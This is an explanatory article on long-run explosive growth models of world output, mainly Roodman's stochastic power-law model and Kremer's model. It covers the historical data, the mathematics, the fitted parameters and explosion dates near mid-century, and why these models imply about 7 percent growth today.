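# Long-run explosive growth models and why they put present growth near 7 percent

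## World output over 12,000 years and what super-exponential growth means

Long-run explosive growth models are models of the world economy in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Economists fit them to estimates of world output that reach back centuries or millennia, then run the fitted equations forward. The usual result is growth of more than 30 percent a year within a few decades. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, presented one such model, fitted to estimates beginning in 10,000 BCE. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assessed that model and asked under what conditions growth could become that fast. Both men worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

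Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, also defines it as the world's population multiplied by average income. The two definitions roughly agree because whatever one person spends becomes someone else's income. GWP can therefore double if either population or average income doubles while the other stays the same. Statisticians also correct for differences in living costs, since a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. In the 1990 dollars that Roodman uses, the 7.62 billion people alive in 2019 had an average income of $9,663, and GWP was $73.6 trillion.

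### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years GWP takes to double if that rate holds. For a growth rate g, written as a fraction, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At low rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so 2 percent growth doubles GWP in about 35 years.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. The economy adds more dollars each year as it gets larger, but its doubling time stays the same. At 3 percent a year, an economy of $100 billion reaches $200 billion after about 23 years and $400 billion after about another 23. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time, so each doubling tends to take less time than the last. On a graph whose vertical axis gives equal space to every tenfold increase, exponential growth is a straight line and super-exponential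 growth curves upward.

The growth rate of gross world product (GWP) has risen over time, so no single rate fits both ends of the record. If GWP had always grown at 3 percent a year to reach $73.6 trillion in 2019, it would have been $1.6 billion, its estimated size in 10,000 BCE, as recently as about 1656. It was actually between $350 billion and $400 billion then. If growth had instead stayed at 0.03 percent a year from 5000 BCE onward, GWP in 2019 would have been about $17 billion, less than a four-thousandth of the real figure.

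According to Davidson, GWP growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 CE and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The corresponding doubling times are about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would rise tenfold again, to 30 percent, within a few decades, though Davidson calls that a naive extrapolation.

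The milestones are round numbers, and the history behind them is less smooth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical account of the model, gives the whole series, which readers can use to calculate the average growth rate between any two dates.

| Period | GWP at start and end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
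|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.60 to 2.02 | 0.005% | about 15,000 years |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 2.02 to 2.87 | 0.035% | about 2,000 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 78.4 to 120 | 0.04% | about 1,600 years |
| 1400–1500 | 190 to 274 | 0.37% | about 190 years |
| 1600–1700 | 350 to 397 | 0.13% | about 550 years |
| 1700–1820 | 397 to 741 | 0.52% | about 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.84% | about 80 years |
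| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1% | about 33 years |
| 1913–1940 | 2,767 to 5,013 | 2.2% | about 32 years |
| 1950–1960 | 5,318 to 8,407 | 4.7% | about 15 years |

On these figures, growth reached 0.31 percent as early as the eleventh century, then fell back. GWP was flat from 1200 to 1300 and shrank slightly in the century of the Black Death. Growth was also slower in the first millennium CE than in the last millennium BCE. No period in the series averages 3 percent until the 1950s, so "shortly after 1900" is too early as a date for the third milestone. It is fair as a description of the era, since GWP grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year from 1913 to 2019. Super-exponential growth in this record is a tendency over long periods, with reversals that could last for centuries.

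### How the long series is built

For every early date, such as 5000 BCE, Roodman estimates world output by multiplying an estimate of population by an estimate of income per head. The two estimates come from different sources.

The population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Scholars estimate such numbers from ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and from the population density that a given kind of farming could support. For income in 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman uses $400 per person a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as the level of bare subsistence. The series begins with 4 million people at $400 each, or $1.6 billion.

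The evidence that incomes were near subsistence is indirect but fairly strong. According to Equitable Growth, a research centre in Washington, world population grew by only about 0.07 percent a year from 5000 BCE to 1345. Populations with ample food and other resources grow by about 2.5 percent a year, so if people had had much more than they needed to subsist, their numbers would have risen much faster.

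From 1 CE onward the series relies mainly on Maddison's work. As Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues describe it, he combined comparisons of income between countries in recent times with long series on the growth of income per head in each country. He gives world figures for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500, and more frequent ones after that. Roodman fills the gaps between the early dates by assuming that income per head moved in step with population. After 2010 he extends the series with United Nations population figures and with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund, which are based on national statistics. Before the Second World War, only ten countries had official estimates of their national income. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) similarly joins Maddison's figures to those of his successors and the World Bank. It starts at 1 CE, and its dollar amounts are not comparable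 with Roodman's because it uses 2021 prices.

Because the series is built this way, almost all of its growth between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE comes from population, which rises about 110-fold while income per head goes from $400 to $625. The claim that GWP growth accelerated over ten thousand years is therefore, for most of that time, a claim that population growth accelerated. Since 1820, income per head has grown more than population, almost fourteenfold compared with about sevenfold.

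### How uncertain the early figures are

The early figures are very uncertain. As a rough guide, Roodman borrows error ranges from HYDE, a database of past population and land use. The ranges are plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for 1 CE, 25 percent for 1700, 5 percent for 1900 and 1 percent for 2000. HYDE's compilers attach no probability to these ranges, so they are not confidence intervals. When Roodman fits his model, he gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of the newest.

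Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak confirmation because researchers have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged some guesswork in their estimates for the earliest periods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Income estimates are even less certain. The economist Brad De Long, who in 1998 extended estimates of world output back to one million BCE, inferred early incomes from the rate of population growth. His method gives a substantial rise in income per head over the first millennium CE, while Maddison's estimates show a slight fall. Roodman's method of filling gaps in the data makes income per head fall from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer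 people shared the same land.

Errors of this kind hardly affect the broad contrast between past and present growth. Suppose the true figure for 1 CE was 75 percent higher or lower than the $78 billion in the series. Holding the figure for 1700 fixed, average annual growth between the two dates would be 0.06 percent in the first case and 0.18 percent in the second, compared with 0.10 percent in the series. All three rates are far below today's 3 percent. The data establish beyond reasonable doubt that growth was once far slower than it is now, but they don't establish that it rose smoothly. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500 or 1600.

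### Two trends that conflict

In contrast to this long acceleration, output per person in the United States has grown steadily, by about 2 percent a year since 1870. This record is much shorter but much better documented. On a graph with the vertical scale described above, output per person follows a nearly straight line, and the Great Depression of the 1930s is the only real interruption. Roodman puts the average since 1820 at 1.7 percent.

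Economists focus on the United States because it represents the frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. A poorer country can grow faster for a time by adopting existing methods, as Japan did, but this catch-up growth fades as the gap closes. In the long run, only frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the leading countries, can keep raising world income per head. American growth has been unusually steady, and Davidson notes that the trend is less striking in other places near the frontier, such as England and Western Europe.

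The two trends conflict partly because one is for total world output and the other is for output per person in a single rich country. But income per person at the frontier also accelerated over a longer period. Roodman uses France as his long-run stand-in for the frontier, and in his figures French income per person grew by about 0.03 percent a year from 1 CE to 1820 and about 1.5 percent a year from 1820 to 2019. The conflict is therefore largely between periods, since growth rose a great deal until about 1900 but has not risen at the frontier since.

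The two trends support different forecasts. Davidson's "standard story" extends frontier growth of about 2 percent and adds a little for catch-up and population. Roodman's version puts world growth at 2.5 percent a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and fewer countries will have catching up left to do. Davidson's "explosive growth story" extends the long acceleration of GWP. Based on the raw data alone, Davidson would give both some weight. He would put more on the standard story for the near future, where its recent, higher-quality data matter most, and progressively more on the long series as the horizon lengthens. That seems reasonable, although the early observations that make the series long are also the least reliable.

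### Explosive growth and the 30 percent threshold

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent a year. That is about ten times the average since 1900, which makes it the next step in the sequence 0.03, 0.3 and 3 percent. He also chose the threshold partly because Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP growth to between 20 and 30 percent a year, and he wanted to know whether economics gave grounds for dismissing her forecasts of when such systems might arrive. A threshold of 25 percent would serve as well, since either rate is too fast for any continuation of the present pattern to produce.

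At 30 percent annual growth, the world economy would double every 2.6 years and grow almost fourteenfold in a decade. The nearest thing to a precedent is China, which averaged 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018 while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson illustrates the pace with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The spread of the mobile phone, from the first commercial handset in 1983 to some 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken about four years.

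Models fitted to the long GWP series predict that growth will pass this threshold within a few decades. They also typically imply that GWP should already be growing by about 7 percent a year, but it grew by about 3.5 percent a year over the two decades before Davidson's report.

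## How long-run explosive models make growth rise with size

The simplest long-run explosive model has only one variable, gross world product. Call it Y, and let t be time in years. The yearly increase in Y depends on Y itself:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Here s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g:

g = sY^B

The constant B is the feedback exponent. Each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever GWP doubles. If B is 1/2, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 41 percent, so GWP has to quadruple for the growth rate to double.

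### From the equation to an explosion date

The equation is easier to solve for x = Y^(−B) than for Y. When B is positive, x shrinks as GWP grows, and it reaches zero only when GWP is infinite. By the chain rule, dx/dt = −B·Y^(−B−1)·dY/dt. Putting sY^(1+B) in place of dY/dt cancels every power of Y and leaves dx/dt = −sB. So x falls by the same amount every year, and a quantity that falls in a straight line hits zero on a definite date. If GWP is Y₀ at time zero, that date is T = Y₀^(−B)/(sB), the explosion date. Converting x back into Y gives the path of GWP:

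Y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

This is a power law, because GWP is a fixed power of the time remaining until T. Substituting it into g = sY^B removes s:

g = 1/[B(T − t)]

The growth rate therefore depends only on B and the number of years left. Suppose B is 1/2. Growth is 2 percent a year a century before the explosion date, 4 percent at 50 years, 8 percent at 25 years and 30 percent at a little under seven years. Each time the remaining period halves, growth doubles and GWP quadruples. (These are rates at an instant. Growth over the following twelve months is somewhat higher, because the rate keeps rising during the year.)

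Output can become infinite by a finite date because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With B at 1/2, that fraction is about 71 percent. If one doubling of GWP takes 100 years, the next takes 71, then 50, then 35, and the endless series adds up to only about 341 years.

If B is zero, Y^B equals 1 and growth stays at s whatever the size of the economy. This is ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. If B is negative, GWP still rises without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year as the economy gets larger. With B at −1, for example, GWP rises by the same number of dollars every year.

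Any positive B, however small, eventually leads to an explosion. The wait is 1/(Bg) years, where g is the present growth rate. At 3 percent growth, it is about 67 years if B is 1/2 and more than 3,300 years if B is 0.01.

To explain what could make B positive, Roodman uses an observation from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted this equation to world population. Exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two separate populations each grow at 2 percent a year, so does their total. A growth rate that depends on total size requires some interaction, which can slow growth, as when people compete for land, or speed it up, as when they copy one another's inventions.

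### Ideas, people and increasing returns

In long-run explosive models, the spread of ideas speeds up growth. New ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas.

Davidson describes this loop in terms of accumulable inputs. An input to production is accumulable if higher output makes it increase faster. Capital, such as machines and buildings, is accumulable because people use part of output to make more of it. Population is accumulable where food is scarce and a larger harvest keeps more children alive. Technology, meaning knowledge of how to produce things, is then accumulable too, because a larger population includes more inventors.

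Economists usually project GWP to 2100 with models that have a much weaker feedback loop. Capital can accumulate in these models, but population and technology growth are inputs, often taken from United Nations projections and an assumed constant rate of technical progress. Extra machines add less and less to output when there are no extra workers to run them, so reinvestment alone can't sustain growth, let alone speed it up.

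Technology differs from the other inputs because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists call this property non-rivalry, and Paul Romer built a theory of growth on it in 1990. Two factories can't use the same machine at once, but they can use the same design. Suppose the world built a copy of every factory and staffed it with equally skilled workers. Output would double without new ideas, because the new factories could use the existing designs. If technology also doubled, so that every factory produced twice as much from the same labour and equipment, output would quadruple. Doubling every accumulable input would therefore more than double output, a property called increasing returns to accumulable inputs.

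In Roodman's numerical example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over each generation, every input grows by as many units as the economy was producing per year when the generation began. The table extends his arithmetic by one generation and adds a case in which technology never improves.

| Generation | Each input | Output per year | Each input except technology, if technology stays at 1 | Output per year in that case |
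|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 | 8 |

With technology fixed, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With technology accumulable, output rises fourfold, then ninefold, then forty-nine-fold.

In this example, the feedback exponent B is 1/2. Output is the square of the common level of the inputs, X, so Y = X². If X increases each year by an amount proportional to output, its growth rate is proportional to X²/X, or X. Output grows twice as fast as X, so its growth rate is also proportional to X, which is Y^(1/2). If output is instead X raised to some other power a, the same steps give B = 1 − 1/a, which is positive exactly when a exceeds 1. In this simple case, growth therefore rises with size exactly when there are increasing returns to accumulable inputs.

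This simple case assumes that a unit of output always produces the same amount of new technology. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, increasing returns may not be enough to make growth rise with the size of the economy.

### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, worked out how the loop behaves when land is scarce and ideas may get harder to find. He started with production. Output depends on technology A, population P and land R:

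Y = A·P^α·R^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Because the amount of land is fixed, R can be set to 1 and dropped. Kremer suggested one-third as a generous estimate of land's share, 1 − α, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies had work outside farming. With α at 2/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59 percent, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

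Next he assumed, as in Thomas Malthus's theory, that income per person stays at a subsistence level, m. If income rises above m, the population grows until crowding brings income back down to m. If income falls below m, the population shrinks. Ashraf and Galor (2011) write in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* that better technology before the industrial era raised income only temporarily and eventually led to a larger population that was not much richer. The historical record is broadly consistent with this. Jones (1999) observed in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years while technology improved and population increased greatly.

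Income per person is A·P^(α−1). Setting it equal to m gives the population that a given technology can support:

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

When α is 2/3, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so it grows three times as fast as technology. Kremer assumed at this stage that population adjusts instantly.

The last equation describes how people produce new ideas:

dA/dt = c·P^λ·A^φ

The constant c measures how productive people are at research. The exponent λ describes the effect of population. If λ is 1, each person is equally likely to invent something however many others there are. λ is below 1 if people duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if a larger population allows more specialisation and exchange of ideas. The exponent φ describes the effect of existing knowledge. It is positive if that knowledge makes further discoveries easier on balance, and negative if they get harder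 because the easy ones have already been made.

Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, c·P^λ·A^(φ−1). The subsistence equation also says that A = m·P^(1−α). Substituting this for A shows how the growth of technology depends on population alone:

growth of A is proportional to P^[λ − (1−α)(1−φ)]

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Since income per person is constant, GWP grows at the same rate as population. The expression in square brackets is therefore the feedback exponent, B. Its first term, λ, is the benefit of having more inventors. The second term is the drag from scarce land and from ideas that get harder to find. Growth rises with size if B is positive, which for φ below 1 means that

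α > 1 − λ/(1 − φ)

Kremer's illustrative values are α = 2/3, λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5. He chose λ and φ so that the model would match both the distant past, when population growth was roughly proportional to population, and modern conditions, in which technology grows at 2 percent a year and population at 1 percent. The right-hand side of the condition is then 1 − 1.2/0.6, or −1. Since 2/3 is well above −1, growth accelerates. B is 6/5 − (1/3)(3/5), or 1.

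The condition fails only if ideas become much harder to find as technology advances. With α at 2/3 and λ at 1, φ would have to be −2 or lower. At −2, each doubling of technology would cut by three-quarters the absolute improvement a given population makes in a year.

Kremer also considered whether technology might have accelerated because existing technology sped up further progress, without population playing a role. Setting λ to 0 and φ to 4 would produce the same past relationship between population and its growth. But every doubling of technology would then make technology grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened when technology roughly doubled after the Second World War. He concluded that the number of people must matter. The argument is fairly persuasive, but it assumes that φ stayed the same throughout history, and Kremer acknowledged that it might not rule out a more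 complicated relationship.

When he fitted the equation to population estimates going back a million years, he found values of B between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on how he weighted the observations and whether the data ended in 1960 or 1980.

### How Lee's and Roodman's models differ

Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. Both models combine fixed natural resources with a population and a technology that each affect the other's growth. But Lee, following the economist Ester Boserup, argued that technology advances because crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer objected that rising incomes should then have weakened the incentive to innovate, but over much of history incomes and the pace of innovation rose together.

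Lee's equations also differ from Kremer's in that, as Roodman describes them, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology rather than on powers. A one-variable equivalent would be g = k·ln Y, where k is a positive constant. Each doubling of output then adds the same number of percentage points to growth, whereas under a power law it would multiply growth by the same factor. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, doubling every 0.69/k years, so growth increases without limit but output is finite at every date.

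Roodman's several-input model returns to powers and adds more accumulable inputs. Output depends on technology A, capital K, population P, skills H and natural resources R:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

In Roodman's model, natural resources are fixed. A share of output is invested in each of the other inputs, and each loses a constant percentage a year as machines wear out, people die, and skills and knowledge fade. Income need not stay at subsistence. New technology comes from spending on it, whereas in Kremer's model it comes directly from people. Roodman also assumes that as technology advances, families invest differently, so that a given amount of output produces fewer people and more skills.

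When capital and skills can accumulate, fixed resources hold growth back much less. In Roodman's example, growth is unstable if φ exceeds −9, compared with −2 in the version of Kremer's model above. Roodman calculates a φ of about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

Steady growth is very hard to produce when every input except natural resources can be accumulated. In general, the inputs either dwindle or grow ever faster. Roodman illustrates this with two simulations in which population starts at 1. If the other inputs start at 0.03107, losses exceed reinvestment and the economy never escapes poverty. If they start at 0.03117, the economy stays almost still for a long time, then begins to grow perceptibly and explodes around 1800. Roodman chose the starting value to produce that date, which could not have been worked out from the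 equations without a simulation.

These simulations also help justify the one-variable equation. As the explosion approaches, losses become negligible and each input comes to follow dY/dt = sY^(1+B), with the same exponent for every input. The approximation is better for a takeoff than for the long near-stasis before it, when income per person hardly changed because population and technology had opposing effects on it.

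### Five isolated regions

Kremer argued that population can drive technology even though populous countries are often not richer, because ideas cross borders. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but its inhabitants can use technology invented anywhere. A fair test of the idea has to compare societies that had no contact with one another.

The end of the last ice age provided a test of Kremer's model. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby, and almost all contact ceased until after 1492. Kremer assumed that the five regions began with similar technology and population density, so larger regions started with more people. His model then implies that the larger regions should have progressed faster.

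| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population about 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.0007 | none | 0 |

By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked several of the mainland's tools, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

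That figure overstates the strength of the evidence. It compares Kremer's theory with pure chance, but anything else that increases with land area would produce the same ranking. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which might by itself explain why Australians did not develop farming. A larger landmass is also likely to contain more such species, so the two explanations are hard to separate with five observations. Kremer also had no direct measure of population in 10,000 BCE and used land area instead.

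The model fits the ranking better than the sizes of the differences. When Kremer set its research productivity to reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density. That productivity was also several times higher than the value he obtained from world population data. He suggested that these mismatches might come from differences in land quality and dates of separation, or from his oversimplified equation for ideas.

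The test therefore supports the idea that larger populations innovate faster, but it can't show that this was the main cause of accelerating growth. According to Davidson, most research on very long-run growth instead emphasises a structural change around the industrial revolution, such as a shift to production that needed less land. He thinks increasing returns were probably important but not the whole explanation.

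### Does infinite output make the models absurd?

Output cannot become infinite, so a model in which it does must be wrong somewhere. Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s founded the standard theory of growth, made this objection in 1994. He distinguished a quantity that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas" from one that passes any limit eventually.

Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits. Physical constraints would stop growth long before output became infinite, but the model might still be accurate until then. Roodman compares the model to classical physics, which works well at ordinary speeds and fails near the speed of light. He identifies several things the equations leave out. Inventions take time to spread, whereas the equations let every improvement raise output everywhere at once. People change how much they consume and invest as circumstances change.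 Production also needs usable energy, and the sun and the earth's interior supply only a limited amount.

A model can make a false prediction about infinity and still be useful for predicting 30 percent growth, so the reply is sound as far as it goes. With B at 1/2, growth rises from 3 to 30 percent while GWP increases a hundredfold. That is a large extrapolation, but the series since 10,000 BCE already covers an increase of about 46,000-fold. However, the reply leaves open where the model stops working. Delays in adopting inventions, for example, might matter little at 3 percent growth and a great deal at 30 percent. The reply shows that explosive growth remains possible, but gives no reason to think it would happen before such limits took effect.

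Rejecting infinite output does not make constant growth the natural alternative. In some models without an outside source of growth, output grows at a constant rate only if the returns to accumulable inputs are exactly constant. If returns are slightly higher, output becomes infinite, and if they are slightly lower, growth fades. According to Davidson, Solow said that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect such luck. Solow's own model avoids the problem by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

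Growth can also rise a great deal in models where output stays finite, such as Lee's. The economist Robin Hanson proposed another in 2000, in which GWP is the sum of several exponentially growing parts. The slower-growing parts dominate at first because they start larger, and the faster ones overtake them later, so total growth rises in steps. Hanson suggested that the next step would bring doubling times measured in days, far faster than 30 percent a year. In Kremer's fuller model, people have fewer children once their incomes are high enough, and for plausible values growth eventually settles at a steady rate.

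Roodman also ran a version of his several-input model in which natural resources slowly renew but production uses them up. The renewal brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. But as output soars, it exhausts the resources, and production collapses almost to zero.

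## Roodman's fitted model, its explosion dates and its 7 percent for the present

The power law describes a smooth path, but plagues, wars and lucky inventions have pushed world output off any such path, sometimes for centuries. Roodman therefore adds random shocks to the equation before he fits it to the record from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The shocks let him attach probabilities to different explosion dates. He also hoped they would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but it remained inevitable in the fitted model.

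### Adding shocks to the equation

The full equation gives the change in GWP, dY, over a very short time, dt:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. The term sY^(1+B) is the power law. The constant δ adds or removes a fixed percentage each year, and it is negative if machines wear out and people forget what they knew. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a new random number at every instant, as likely to be negative as positive, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

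Good and bad luck partly cancel over time, so the typical total shock over 100 years is only ten times that of a single year. Dividing the last term by Y gives σY^(B/2), the standard deviation of a year's growth. About two-thirds of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the average. This standard deviation rises with Y, so shocks become larger in percentage terms as the economy grows.

A computer can use the equation to simulate a possible history of the world. It starts with GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, calculates the expected growth over the next tenth of a year, adds a random shock of the right size, and repeats the process from the new GWP. Roodman calls each run a rollout. Of the 20 he plots, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Early luck matters a great deal because a larger economy grows faster, so a useful invention that comes a thousand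 years sooner also brings forward the growth that follows it.

Roodman chose this form for the shocks mainly because it makes the mathematics manageable. Replacing Y with x = Y^(−B), as in the version without shocks, turns the equation into one that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that finance theorists later used to model interest rates. On average x still falls by almost the same amount each year, but it now fluctuates as it falls, and the explosion comes when x reaches zero. Feller's solution gives the exact probability of every later value of GWP, given its value today. But B now governs both growth and the size of the shocks, and Roodman warns that this rigidity may lead him to misjudge how random history has been.

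### How Roodman fits the model

Roodman fits the model to 36 observations of GWP by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values of the four parameters that make the whole record most likely. For any choice of values, the formula gives the probability that GWP would grow from $1.60 billion in 10,000 BCE to $2.02 billion in 5000 BCE, then from $2.02 billion to $2.87 billion over the next thousand years, and so on through all 35 steps. Roodman combines these probabilities, giving less weight to the older and less certain observations.

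Kremer had instead compared the average growth rate in each period with population at its start. That method attaches one random error to each period, however long it is, and ignores how an early shock changes growth for the rest of the period. To compare the methods, Roodman simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552, sampled each one as sparsely as the real record, and used both methods to estimate B from the samples. His own method was almost unbiased, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05. Estimates from Kremer's method were slightly too high on average and had a standard deviation of 0.136. The comparison favours Roodman's method because his own equation generated the histories, but it shows that 36 observations are enough to estimate B fairly precisely if the equation is right.

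Roodman's preferred fit uses GWP figures for only every tenth year from 1950, plus 2019, although annual figures exist. This choice affects the results a good deal, though in principle the spacing should not matter. Annual figures include booms and recessions, after which GWP tends to return towards its trend. The model has no such tendency, so Roodman expects these short cycles to bias B downwards.

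His preferred estimates are as follows.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.000147 | 0.000058 | General pace of growth |
| B | 0.552 | 0.049 | How strongly growth rises with GWP |
| δ | −0.000034 | 0.000127 | Constant yearly gain or loss |
| σ | 0.00457 | 0.00092 | Size of the shocks |

With B at 0.552, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 47 percent, and the growth rate doubles when GWP grows to about three and a half times its earlier level. The 95 percent range for B runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.65, well above zero. Roodman also fits a version with s set to zero, in which the growth rate does not tend to rise with GWP, and a standard statistical test decisively rejects it.

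The estimate of δ is a loss of 0.003 percent a year, indistinguishable from zero. Buildings and skills decay far faster. Roodman suggests that such a low rate makes sense only if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run, since people rarely lose them.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Roodman also converts the estimate of B into a value of about 0.2 for φ, the effect of existing technology on the productivity of research spending. The standard error is 0.18, so the result is compatible with zero, which would mean that ideas get neither easier nor harder to find. It is far above the −3 that he calculated from recent American data. Davidson suggests that the long-run figure may be too high because it reflects one-off changes, such as better institutions for research and business innovation. If so, part of the acceleration that the model attributes to size had causes that need not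 recur.

The estimated shocks look too large for modern times. With the estimates, the standard deviation of a year's growth, σY^(B/2), is about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE, 5 points in 1950 and 10 points in 2019. If the last figure were right, growth would fall below −3 percent or rise above 17 percent in about one year in three. In Roodman's series, the lowest annual growth since 1950 is −0.7 percent, in 2009, and the highest is 7.3 percent, in 1964. Roodman warned of this kind of error. The equation requires shocks to grow with GWP, but the modern economy has been much steadier than that.

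### The explosion dates

Starting from GWP in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047. Roodman gives a 95 percent range of 16 years either side, or 2031 to 2063. This range measures how precisely the data determine the median. Future luck adds its own spread. If the parameters are held at their estimated values, Roodman's formula puts 80 percent of explosion dates between about 2041 and 2056. (That interval is a calculation from his estimates, not one he reports.)

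Growth becomes explosive somewhat before the explosion date. Davidson gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. On a smooth path with B at 0.552, growth would pass 30 percent around 2040, about seven years before the explosion. The three-year difference is small compared with the width of Davidson's range, and may arise because he wrote his own code for fitting the model.

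In the model, an explosion is almost certain to happen eventually. Roodman calculates the chance that it never happens, starting from 2019, at about 1 in 10^69. The chance is so small because only an almost total collapse could prevent an explosion. According to the estimates, an economy tends to shrink if its output is below about $69 million a year, because losses then outweigh reinvestment. That is the output of some 170,000 people at subsistence, and present GWP is about a million times larger. The threshold is very uncertain because it depends on δ.

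The figure of 1 in 10^69 includes the randomness of history but assumes that the equation is correct and will remain so. Roodman makes the same qualification about his simulations, which allow for errors in the parameters but not in the structure of the equation. The figure is therefore not the probability that the world will avoid explosive growth. It shows that shocks alone do not stop the model from reaching infinity.

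When the simulations start from 10,000 BCE instead, the median explosion date is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a good fit for a model with four parameters. But the level of GWP can stay near the middle of the range for a long time while its growth rate departs from the prediction.

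### How the dates change with the data

Roodman fits the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two begin in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one version uses every year after 1950 and the other uses only every tenth year. He does not report the growth rates in the last column, which come from substituting his estimates of s and B, and 2019 GWP for Y, into sY^B.

| Start of series | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion date | Standard error (years) | Growth rate at 2019 GWP |
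|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.518 | 2060 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 1 million BCE | Every tenth year | 0.630 | 2041 | 7 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.429 | 2073 | 14 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every tenth year | 0.552 | 2047 | 8 | 7.1% |

All four median explosion dates fall this century. But using annual data delays the explosion by about two decades and lowers the implied present growth rate to between 4.4 and 5.0 percent. The 7 percent figure therefore depends partly on Roodman's decision to leave out most of the recent observations. His reason is sound, and both fits to annual data fail his tests of whether the observations are scattered as the model implies. The fits to every tenth year pass one of those tests, which checks how evenly the observations are spread across the predicted range, but he concedes that they may pass only because fewer observations make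 a failure harder to detect.

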